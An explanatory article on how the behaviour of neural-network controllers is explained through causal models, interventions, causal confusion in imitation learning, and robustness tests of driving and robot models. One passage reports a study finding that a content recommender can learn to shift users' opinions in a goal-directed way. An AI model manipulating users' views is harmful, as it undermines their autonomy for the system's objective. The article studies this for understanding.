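# Explaining What Neural Network Controllers Do: Causes, Methods and Limits

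## What a learned controller is and in what sense it is a black box

A controller is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Engineers wrote the rules for thermostats and conventional airliner autopilots, so anyone with the documentation can look up why the heating came on. In a learned controller, a neural network chooses the actions, using rules it learned in training. Such networks steer cars, fly aircraft, move robot arms and operate software. When one brakes on an empty road, there is no line of code to look up, so people have to find the explanation by other means.

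### Observation, action, reward and policy

A controller and its surroundings form a loop. The controller receives an observation, such as a camera image, which usually covers only part of the situation. It takes an action, the action helps to determine the next situation, and a new observation follows. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, write the loop as four equations:

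w(t) = W(w(t−1), a(t−1), ω)
o(t) = O(w(t), ω)
m(t) = M(m(t−1), o(t), ω)
a(t) = A(m(t), ω)

Here w is the state of the world, o the observation, m the controller's memory and a its action, each at time step t. ω is a random seed that stands for every chance event in the run. With ω fixed, a simulated run repeats exactly, so an analyst can replay it with one thing changed.

The last two equations make up the policy, the rule that maps what the controller has observed to what it does. A policy can also be probabilistic, for instance braking nine times in ten in a given situation and coasting otherwise. Reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, such as a small plus for every metre travelled and a large minus for a collision. It is used in training, and a finished controller can run without receiving any. Saying that a car braked "to get reward" therefore describes how its policy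 was trained, not an input the policy had at the time.

There are two main ways to train a controller. One is imitation, in which the developer records an expert at work and trains the network to reproduce the expert's choices. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it as fitting a function that maps each observation to the expert's action at that moment. The method needs few resources but has a known weakness. Once the network is in control, its own actions lead it into situations that may drift away from those the expert's actions produced in the recordings.

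Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The controller tries actions, and the algorithm changes the policy to increase the total long-run reward. Reward often comes late (in chess, for example, the loss may come only after sixty moves), so the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions were responsible for it. This problem is called credit assignment.

Neither imitation learning nor reinforcement learning records why the controller takes a particular action. The recordings used in imitation show the expert's actions without the reasons for them. A reward function specifies which results score well, but not which features of the scene the policy learns to depend on.

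### What is inside the network

The network that holds the policy does arithmetic. Suppose a very small network sets a car's brake pressure, from 0 to 1, and has two inputs: the speed v in metres per second and the distance d in metres to the nearest obstacle. It has one layer of two units between the inputs and the output.

h₁ = max(0, 2v − d)
h₂ = max(0, v − 25)
brake = 0.05 h₁ + 0.1 h₂

The fixed numbers (2, −1, −25, 0.05 and so on) are the weights, although the constant −25 is strictly a "bias". The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with the input. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from an obstacle, h₁ is 10 and h₂ is 0, and the car brakes at half pressure.

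A patient reader can work out what this network does. Since 2v is the distance the car covers in two seconds, the first unit becomes active only when the obstacle is less than two seconds away. The second unit adds pressure above 90 kilometres an hour, whether or not there is an obstacle. But these weights were chosen to make the network easy to understand. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in whatever direction lowers the error or raises the reward. This procedure does not favour units that represent something as simple as a two-second gap.

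A neural network's size makes it harder to understand. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) report that networks in their field usually have thousands, if not millions, of parameters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe transformers, the network design behind today's language models, as having hundreds of layers and billions of parameters. These larger networks still do the same kind of arithmetic. A vision-language-action model, the type now common in robotics research, converts a camera image and a written instruction into lists of numbers, passes them through such layers and outputs movements for the robot. A language-model agent outputs text. A surrounding program runs some of this text as commands to a browser or a database, then feeds the results back into the network as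 its next observation.

### Two senses of "black box"

People who call such a network a black box may mean that nobody can look inside it, or that looking inside does not help.

The first meaning is older and comes from electrical engineering. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a general treatment in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. In one of Ashby's examples, a secret bomb-sight had become defective, and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. The only evidence in such an investigation is a dated list of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the protocol. He argued that no investigator can learn more about the box than can be obtained by re-coding that list.

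The list may establish a good deal about the controller's behaviour, but not how it is wired. Suppose current must flow between two points only when relays X and Y are both energised. Two contacts in series will do this, and so will an indefinitely large number of other networks, a result that Ashby credits to Claude Shannon. Tests on a sealed controller can therefore establish what it responds to without establishing how it computes the response. Ashby also warned that a box may have states to which no input can return it. His examples included an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and an animal that learns. A controller that keeps learning in service raises the same difficulty, unless somebody kept a copy from before the incident.

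In the second sense, a controller is a black box because people cannot understand how it works, even when they can inspect all of it. An engineer can print out every weight and activation and still not know why the car braked. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are merely proprietary, and puts deep networks in the first group. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is proprietary, so a defendant could not inspect it even if its formula were simple. Déletang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the designers of a learned agent know its architecture, training algorithm and data but generally cannot predict its behaviour.

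Which difficulty a person faces depends on their level of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) matches three levels of access to typical investigators, and the first three rows of the table below follow that scheme.

| Who investigates | What they can usually inspect | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weights, activations, training data | Nobody can read the network |
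| A company that runs another firm's model | Logs, instructions to the model, records of its actions | The network is sealed, and unreadable if opened |
| A regulator or outside incident team | Inputs, outputs, and whatever the developer hands over | The same |
| Anyone who downloads published weights | Weights and activations, often not the training data | Nobody can read the network, and its history may be missing |

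The last row exists because some companies release their models in part. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples, but notes that competition has made companies in general more secretive. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of the most capable commercial models can often only send queries and read the answers, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

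Sources define the middle term, "grey-box", differently. In the forensic scheme, it covers logs and records of tool use but nothing from inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for a partial view of the model's operation, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the system draws its output. The difference matters in practice because, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out, an evaluator with those probabilities can directly estimate how a model's behaviour is distributed, while one without them has to run the model many times and count the results.

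Learning algorithms also differ in what they treat as a black box. Most networks get their weights from gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each weight would alter the error. This requires access to the network's internals, but not an understanding of what any weight is for. Evolutionary methods try many settings of the weights and keep those with the best scores, so they can treat the network as a black box. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form treats the surroundings as a black box, using only the observation and reward that follow each action. Behavioural cloning treats the human expert the same way. In driving, for example, it uses a record of what the driver saw and did, without information about which part of the view the driver was acting on.

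### A causal model of braking

That gap in the record is where causes come in. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that learns to drive from images showing both the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. A reduced version is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In each video frame t there are three variables, each either 0 or 1:

- S(t): the obstacle sensor reports something ahead.
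- B(t): the car brakes.
- L(t): the dashboard lamp is lit.

While a human drives and the recorder runs, three equations hold:

S(t) = f(S(t−1), U(t))
B(t) = S(t)
L(t) = B(t−1)

In the first equation, an obstacle tends to stay in view from one frame to the next, and U(t) stands for everything else that makes obstacles come and go. This equation ignores how braking affects when the car reaches the obstacle. In the second, the driver brakes when there is an obstacle and not otherwise. In the third, the lamp lights one frame after braking starts and goes out one frame after it stops. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation like these for each. The two sides of an equation can't be swapped, because the quantities on the right are the direct causes of the one on the left.

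The model's graph has arrows from S(t−1) to S(t), from S(t) to B(t), and from B(t−1) to L(t), but none from the lamp to the brake in the same frame. The lamp and the brake still match almost perfectly in the recordings, differing only in the frame where braking begins and in the frame after it ends. They match because of a confounder, a common cause of both. The obstacle one frame ago made the driver brake, which lit the lamp, and the same obstacle is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. De Haan and colleagues identify the confounder in the general case as the whole previous state together with the previous action.

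An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. To light the lamp by hand is to strike out L(t) = B(t−1), write L(t) = 1 in its place and leave the other equations alone. The notation for this is do(L(t) = 1), and it marks a difference that ordinary statistics does not express:

P(B(t) = 1 | L(t) = 1) is close to 1.
P(B(t) = 1 | do(L(t) = 1)) = P(B(t) = 1).

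The first line describes frames in which the lamp happened to be lit, and the driver is braking in nearly all of them. The second describes frames in which someone lit the lamp. The driver brakes exactly as often as usual in those frames, because the lamp has no influence on him. By contrast, setting the sensor's variable with do(S(t) = 1) puts on the brake in that frame and the lamp in the next.

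A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. The driver braked in frame 57. Would he have braked if there had been no obstacle? To answer this, the analyst uses the record to infer what they can about the background conditions of that frame, changes the one variable, and works out the rest. Here S(57) = 0 gives B(57) = 0, so he would not have braked. Such questions are harder to answer if the driver sometimes looks away. If the road was empty and he did not brake, whether he would have braked for an obstacle depends on where he was looking, which the recording does not show. For a controller in a simulator, the stored seed fixes such background conditions, so the analyst can rerun the same frame with an obstacle added.

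When a trained network replaces the driver, the equation for the brake becomes B(t) = π(S(t), L(t)), where π is the learned policy. The other two equations stay the same. Depending on the weights, the graph may now have an arrow from lamp to brake. Training on the recordings does little to favor the sensor over the lamp, because a rule that copied the lamp would match the driver in all but a few frames of each episode. A policy's reliance on something that accompanied the right action in training, but was not the reason for it, is called causal confusion.

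### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

If an engineer finds such an arrow, the engineer can explain the braking, but the controller still cannot. *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a master's thesis at Reykjavík University, bases its terminology on this difference. It calls a system interpretable if others can analyse it, and explainable if the system is itself "capable of valid explanation". To give a valid explanation, the system must support its account with arguments that refer to a network of causal relations, so it has to represent causes and reason backwards from an event to its causes. Rörbeck holds that, by this standard, neural networks sold as explainable are at best interpretable.

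Part of that verdict follows from the definition, which makes causal knowledge a requirement for being "valid". The rest is an empirical claim, that networks learn only associations, and it needs its own evidence. Separating the two abilities is useful whether or not that claim is true, because a system that experts can take apart may still be unable to give a sound account of itself.

Other authors use these terms differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that explainability requires interpretability, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the two words mean the same. Of 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 thought the terms interchangeable. Rudin nearly reverses Rörbeck's ranking of the two. She prefers interpretable models, whose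 form people can follow directly, and uses "explainable" machine learning to mean attaching a second model to a black box to explain it. Rudin would still call a network that specialists have partly decoded a black box, although it would count as interpretable under Rörbeck's definition.

Heuillet and colleagues list domain experts, people affected by the decisions, developers, executives and regulators as those who need explanations, for purposes ranging from repairing a fault to proving compliance. For a controller, most of their requests reduce to three questions: why did it take this action, what would have made it act otherwise, and should it do the same next time? The braking model turns the first into a specific question about which arrows lead into B(t), and the second into one about frame 57 with one value changed. Answering the third also requires a forecast of what the action will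 cause and a standard for judging the result, and the brake equation contains neither.

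## Whether an explanation of behaviour has to cite causes

In the braking model, "why did the car brake?" is a question about causes. Not everyone accepts that an explanation has to cite causes, and people often explain a machine's behaviour by its purpose instead, for example by saying that a car braked to avoid a pedestrian.

Suppose a network trained on the recordings has replaced the driver and has learned to brake if the sensor detects an obstacle or the dashboard lamp is lit. A pedestrian crosses and the car stops. By frame 90 the pedestrian has gone, so S(90) = 0. But the car was braking in frame 89, so the lamp is lit in frame 90 and the network brakes again. This lights the lamp for frame 91, and the car stays stopped on an empty road until somebody intervenes. Why did it brake in frame 90?

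### The case for requiring causes

"Because the lamp was lit" is a causal answer. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed something else. If someone covers the lamp in frame 90, the network does not brake, so the lamp explains its braking. The lamp does not explain the human driver's braking, since lighting it by hand would not have made him brake. An intervention is needed to tell the driver and the network apart because their statistics are almost the same.

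Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation formally using structural causal models. They object that older accounts, based on logical implication or statistical relevance, do not capture the direction of explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but it would be odd to explain the height by the shadow. Similarly, a falling barometer does not explain rain, because making it rise would not stop the rain.

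Their definition also depends on what the questioner already knows. It starts from all the situations that the questioner considers possible. A fact then explains an outcome if four conditions hold:

1. The outcome occurs in every one of those situations.
2. Wherever the fact holds, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the fact would do as well.
4. The fact holds in some of the situations but not in others, so the questioner does not know it yet.

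An engineer who knows the learned rule but hears only that the car braked must consider three possibilities: an obstacle, a lit lamp, or both. "The lamp was lit" meets all four conditions, and so does "There was an obstacle" until the engineer sees footage of the empty road. If both were present, each still counts as a cause, because either would have been enough without the other. A passenger can see the road and the lamp but does not know the rule. For such people, Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the causal model. They borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear where he worked.

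Some events have no explanation under this definition. In one example, a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty tube can cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons when the tube is fine, so the tube does not fully explain the blank screen. If someone names the unknown factor and adds it to the model as a variable, it becomes an explanation. Halpern and Pearl remark that people have introduced gods, and medical names for clusters of symptoms, in this way. "A perception anomaly" in an accident report may be no better, unless the investigators can also say how to detect one or what would have prevented it.

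Thórisson (2021) sets a looser requirement in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, as part of an argument that learning itself needs explanation. He holds that a good explanation refers to relations among the parts of a phenomenon and its context, "especially (but not only) causal relations". Part-whole relations also count. In frame 90, for example, a reader who did not know that the dashboard is part of the image the network receives would find it hard to see how a lamp could affect the brake. But Thórisson's test of a valid explanation is close to Woodward's, since the explanation has to identify a sequence of events and conditions without which the outcome would have been different.

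### Explanations that cite no cause

Some researchers in explainable AI use a much broader definition. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio et al., 2021) defines explaining as describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. The facts can be mathematical parts of the model, such as the equation for the boundary between two classes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, uses the same terms. Under this usage, an algorithm that produces a heatmap of an image's important features is an explanation, and the meaning a person then gives the heatmap is an interpretation.

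This definition does not require an explanation to cite a cause. The statement "The car has braked in every frame since frame 80, and the lamp has been lit since frame 81" cites none, yet it could help an engineer find the fault. But an equally accurate description of the recordings could lead the same engineer to think that the lamp made the human driver brake. The definition therefore needs a test of whether a person has understood. If the test is whether they can say what would happen with the lamp covered, understanding requires causal knowledge.

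Mathematical explanations are harder to fit into a causal account. In *Because Without Cause* (2016), the philosopher Marc Lange discusses a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and how she hands them out makes no difference. Woodward himself accepted that some explanations show how things would have been different without describing a possible intervention. His example was an argument that the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space-time, which nobody can change.

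A controller's behaviour can be explained in a similar way. Suppose the car brakes just as hard for a drifting plastic bag as for a child, and retraining never fixes this. The network's inputs are identical in the two cases, because the sensor gives 1 and the lamp is off in both. A network without memory or randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so no choice of weights could make it treat the two differently. This is a real explanation, and it is useful because it shows that more retraining won't help. But it applies only if the sensor and the lamp are the network's only inputs, which is a causal fact about the car. The engineer also needs causal knowledge to work out that a better sensor would help.

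### Explanations by purpose

"The car braked to avoid hitting someone" seems to explain an action by its effect, but an effect cannot cause an earlier action, and in frame 90 there was nobody to hit.

For human action, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (Donald Davidson, 1963) gives the standard reply, which is that the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action. Many philosophers at the time held that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. Davidson pointed out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A driver may have reason to brake both to annoy the driver behind and to avoid hitting a child ahead. If he brakes for the child, Davidson argued, that is because this reason, and not the other, caused him to brake.

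Davidson later conceded that a wish can cause what someone does without being their reason for doing it. A climber may want to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought may unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. This seems to be because the wish did not guide his action towards its result.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for something like this guidance that can be applied to machines. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. Because of ice, the mouse slides the opposite way from its choice with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets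 the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30.

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that was going right for the cheese will switch to left. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, since choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that goes right out of habit won't switch in either case. To represent such experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable in the causal model with a second variable, which stands for the rule that determines the first one's value. An arrow from the rule for where the mouse ends up to the mouse's decision rule means that the mouse would choose differently if its choices had different effects.

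A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat also fails, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its creation process passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights are frozen. There can be exceptions, since a controller with a memory may detect the effects of its actions and adjust during a run.

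The car in the example has no such memory. If a mechanic reversed the pedals, the human driver would soon notice, but the network would keep pressing the same pedal and accelerate towards the next pedestrian. "To avoid hitting someone" describes the driver's purpose, and it applies to the network only in the sense that the network learned from his driving.

The test can also correct a mistaken view of a system's goals. Kenton and colleagues found that a content recommender trained on the clicks predicted by a model of the user can influence users' opinions in a goal-directed way, depending on where the user model comes from. Earlier researchers had proposed this design and argued that it would give the recommender no incentive to change opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions and therefore the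 recommender's policy, which meets the test for goal-directed influence.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations by purpose on different grounds. He considers decisions about bail, loans and welfare, where people want to know whether a decision was justified. He argues that an account in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for this if it tracks the system's behaviour, even if it is not faithful to the network's workings. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a rational player that wants to win.

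Predicting a chess program's moves from its goal works in unfamiliar positions because a program that searches ahead would choose another move if the one it chose led to a worse result. "It wants to avoid pedestrians" also predicts the car's behaviour well, up to frame 90. An account can fit every case so far and still fail in the next one if the system was never sensitive to the goal attributed to it.

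The same problem affects attempts to measure purpose from behaviour alone. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) considers intentions to be causes of behaviour and estimates them for self-driving cars. For example, the method measures a car's intention to let a pedestrian cross as the probability, calculated from observed driving, that the car will reach a situation where it does so. Montese notes that this number mixes what the car tends to choose with what its surroundings make easy, and is working on separating the two. The car in frame 90 could still score highly for avoiding collisions by never moving off.

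### How people explain a self-driving car

People still readily explain machines in terms of purpose. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people in the United States short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person watched 7 of 14 scenes and answered four prompts about a blue car: what it did, why it took these actions over others to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. The researchers told half the writers that the car was self-driving. A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 answers to the last three prompts for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were.

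In the statistical model, answers about purpose and influence scored slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene, by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) respectively. The purpose prompt therefore did no better than the ordinary causal one. Across all prompts, the best predictor of an answer's rating was how much it seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. Whether the writers thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 138 of 361 answers (38%) included wording such as "wait to" or "in order to".

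The ratings measure how satisfying people find an explanation, which may not match how well it helps them predict the car. Gyevnar and colleagues do not settle whether it does. They also cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a simple program that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, in which participants were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. The wording of the prompts may account for part of the difference between the two studies, since the counterfactual prompt used by Gyevnar and colleagues was a request for changes to a scene, not for an explanation.

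The ratings also could not show whether an explanation was faithful, because the raters saw only the car's movements. Gyevnar and colleagues describe explanations by purpose as "still implicitly causal", meaning that the car stopped because it computed that not stopping would be worse. This may be true of a car that compares the likely results of its options, but the network in frame 90 makes no such comparison. Someone watching from above could still give the same satisfying explanation for both systems.

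### Four causal questions about one action

Even people who agree that they want a cause may be asking about different things. To see this for frame 90, suppose that the network computes its rule with two units:

h₁ = max(0, S)
h₂ = max(0, L − S)
brake = h₁ + h₂

The first unit is active when there is an obstacle, and the second when the lamp is lit and there is no obstacle.

| Question | Answer for frame 90 | What the answer lets an engineer predict |
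|---|---|---|
| What in the input caused the braking? | The lit lamp | Covering the lamp will release the brake, and a lamp that lights by mistake will stop the car |
| What inside the network caused it? | The second unit, h₂ = 1 | Deleting that unit will cure the fault, and the car will still brake for obstacles |
| What did the braking cause in the world? | A lit lamp in frame 91, and so more braking | Releasing the brake for a single frame will free the car until the next obstacle |
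| What in training produced the policy? | Recordings that showed the lamp, and a training method that hardly penalised using it | Another network trained on these recordings may have the same fault, but one trained without the dashboard in view cannot |

Answering one question does not settle the others. Suppose the network computed g₁ = max(0, S + L), g₂ = max(0, S + L − 1) and brake = g₁ − g₂. Its output would match the original network's for every combination of obstacle and lamp, so the lamp would still be the cause in the input. In frame 90, however, the active unit would be g₁, and if it were deleted the car would never brake. An engineer who knew only about the lamp could not tell which network was in the car, or whether removing a unit was safe.

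The effects of braking depend on the car's wiring. If the lamp were disconnected, the same network would brake only for obstacles. The answer about training is the hardest to check, because that requires training another network under different conditions.

People tend to confuse the last two questions when they explain behaviour by its purpose. For a network with frozen weights, "It braked to prevent a collision" can at best mean that braking prevented collisions during training and that this helped to shape the policy. The sentence sounds like a claim about what this braking would cause, but it can be true in the training sense even when braking prevents nothing, as in frame 90.

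### When an explanation needs causal content

Not every explanation has to cite causes. The explanation of why the car could not tell a bag from a child does not depend on what caused the car to brake on any particular occasion, and a plain description can also help people. But anyone who uses an explanation to change a controller's behaviour, or to predict it under new conditions, needs information about causes.

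Correlations are enough to predict behaviour under familiar conditions. Someone who has watched the recordings can predict the driver's braking from the lamp, just as people predict rain from a barometer. But if a fault leaves the lamp permanently on, the driver carries on as before, while the network stops the car and keeps it there. The recordings alone could not have shown this difference, because the lamp and the brake went together in both cases. Some correlations survive a change of conditions, but knowing in advance which ones will survive requires some knowledge of what produces them.

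An explanation can have causal content without describing the network's internals. Saying that a chess program is trying to win has causal content if the program would play differently when its moves had different results. The causal knowledge someone needs depends on what they plan to change. Someone repairing the network needs to understand its units, while preventing the same fault in the next network requires knowing how this one was trained. An investigator can find out what in the input made the car brake without examining the network's internals, but must be able to vary the input.

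## Testing from outside what a controller responds to

Varying a controller's input to see what it responds to is an ordinary experiment, with five steps:

1. State at least two hypotheses about what the controller responds to, such as the obstacle or the dashboard lamp.
2. Find an input for which they predict different actions, such as a lit lamp on an empty road.
3. Produce that input by intervention and leave everything else as it was.
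4. Repeat the trial, because the policy or its surroundings may involve chance.
5. Compare the actions with what each hypothesis predicted.

Recordings of past behaviour are a poor substitute, because they may contain few inputs on which the hypotheses disagree, or none.

### The lamp in a recording of 1,000 frames

Suppose a recording of the human driver has 1,000 frames and ten obstacles, each in view for ten frames. The driver brakes in 100 frames, and the lamp lags behind the brake by one frame. A policy that brakes only when the lamp is lit misses the first frame of each braking episode and keeps braking for one frame after the episode ends. Over ten episodes it makes 20 errors, so it agrees with the driver in 980 frames.

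When this policy drives, it brakes for none of ten obstacles. The lamp lights only after the car brakes, and the car brakes only if the lamp is lit, so neither ever happens. In the recording, the driver started every episode by reacting to the obstacle, which the policy never learned to do.

The table compares this policy with three others that the same recording might have produced.

| The network brakes for | Frames that match the recording | Empty road, lamp forced on | Obstacle, lamp forced off | Ten obstacles, network driving |
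|---|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacle | 1,000 | Does not brake | Brakes | Brakes for all ten |
| The lamp | 980 | Brakes | Does not brake | Brakes for none |
| Either one | 990 | Brakes | Brakes | Stops for the first and stays there |
| Only both together | 990 | Does not brake | Does not brake | Brakes for none |

All four policies match at least 98% of the recording, but the two forced trials give a different pair of answers for each.

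An analyst who looked only at the 20 recorded frames in which the lamp and the obstacle do not match could not distinguish the lamp policy from a policy with a short memory that reacts to obstacles one frame late. Both are wrong in all 20, and their outputs are identical throughout the recording because the lamp shows whether there was an obstacle one frame earlier. The late policy would still brake for all ten obstacles. The analyst can tell the two apart by forcing the lamp on when the road has been empty for a while, since only the lamp policy will brake.

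### Six experiments on simulated agents

Déletang and colleagues applied this procedure to agents trained by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. They worked as if they knew nothing about the agents' training and asked six kinds of question.

| Question | What the analysts changed |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide the agent, or something that accompanies it? | The reward's location and the type of floor |
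| Does the agent use an internal memory, or its surroundings? | The agent's position in the middle of a run |
| Does it succeed across a whole class of tasks? | The part of the room that held the reward |
| What would it have done in a different setting? | Which of two gates was open, in a calculation based on similar agents |
| Which of two agents leads, and which copies? | The direction in which one of them stepped |
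| Through which steps does a condition affect the result? | Whether a door was open and whether the agent picked up the key |

In the reward experiment, a T-shaped maze had a pill at the end of its left or right arm and a floor of grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where each floor type always came with the pill on the same side, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill side. Both looked competent in mazes with the pairings agent A had trained on. When the pill was on the left in these mazes, each agent went left with probability 0.996.

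The analysts then placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor. Agent B still went left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability of doing so fell to 0.536. Agent A had learned to choose its direction from the floor. When the analysts changed the floor instead, agent A's choice followed it with probability 0.996 for one type and 0.987 for the other, while agent B's stayed close to even.

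Two formulas show why watching could not have settled this. T is the arm the agent chooses, R the pill's side and F the floor type:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)
P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

In matched mazes, a pill on the left always appears with the same floor type, so the observational sum has a single term. The interventional sum also needs a term for what the agent does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the other type, a combination that never occurs in matched mazes.

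In the memory experiment, a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the far end. The agents could see only one tile around them, so they had to carry this information along the corridor. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, but both nearly always turned the correct way. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand.

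Near the end of the corridor, the analysts pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still turned correctly with probability 0.996, but for the other agent the probability was only 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. This second agent had been following the wall on the correct side and turning where it led. In an undisturbed run, the agent's position always agrees with the cue, so correct turns could come from either remembering the cue or following the wall.

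Repeating a test matters because a single trial may provide little evidence. In the experiment on copying, two agents step left or right at the same moment, and the copier moves at random in 10% of steps. Observation alone leaves the probability that the blue agent leads at 0.5. After the red agent is pushed left once, that probability falls to 0.361 if the blue agent also goes left and rises to 0.823 if the blue agent goes right.

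### How imitation produces the fault

De Haan and colleagues demonstrated causal confusion in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, with and without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, the previous action was shown as a small numeral on the screen.

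All the networks made almost no errors on demonstrations not used in training. But when put in control, those that received the previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network with this extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

De Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out data better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). This is weaker evidence than the five controlled tasks because the collision counts varied widely between runs and nobody intervened on the history input.

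As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues searched for the variables that really caused the expert's actions. Each of the n input variables may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They trained one network to act under any of these graphs by giving it, along with each observation, a list of the variables it was allowed to use. They then looked for the right list by intervention, either by letting the network drive with different lists and comparing the total rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the lists led to different actions. Thirty variables allow more than a billion lists, so they estimated a separate weight for each variable instead of trying every list.

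Comparing rewards identified the correct variables in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it made the network perform as well as one that had never seen the number. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. Comparing rewards on a real road would require letting the lamp policy drive. The method also needs inputs already separated into meaningful variables, and de Haan and colleagues had tested it only in simple synthetic settings.

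Later remedies require less. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on the state in which a run starts, and need neither an expert to question nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influenced the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to train the network to rely on the same parts of the image.

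### Recent tests on robots and cars

Robot models with excellent benchmark scores have the same fault. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten vision-language-action models. One of them, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in only 15.8% when the camera was moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target object was somewhere new, which suggests that they had learned to reach for a location more than for a particular object.

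Rewording the instructions lowered success rates much less. OpenVLA-OFT, another of the models, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model understands language well, it picks out keywords, or it hardly uses the instruction. When they left the instruction blank, success barely changed on tasks about picking up particular objects, but fell markedly on long tasks. When they replaced the target in both the instruction and the goal, for example asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A model that understood the instruction, or even matched its keywords, should have reached for the tomato sauce.

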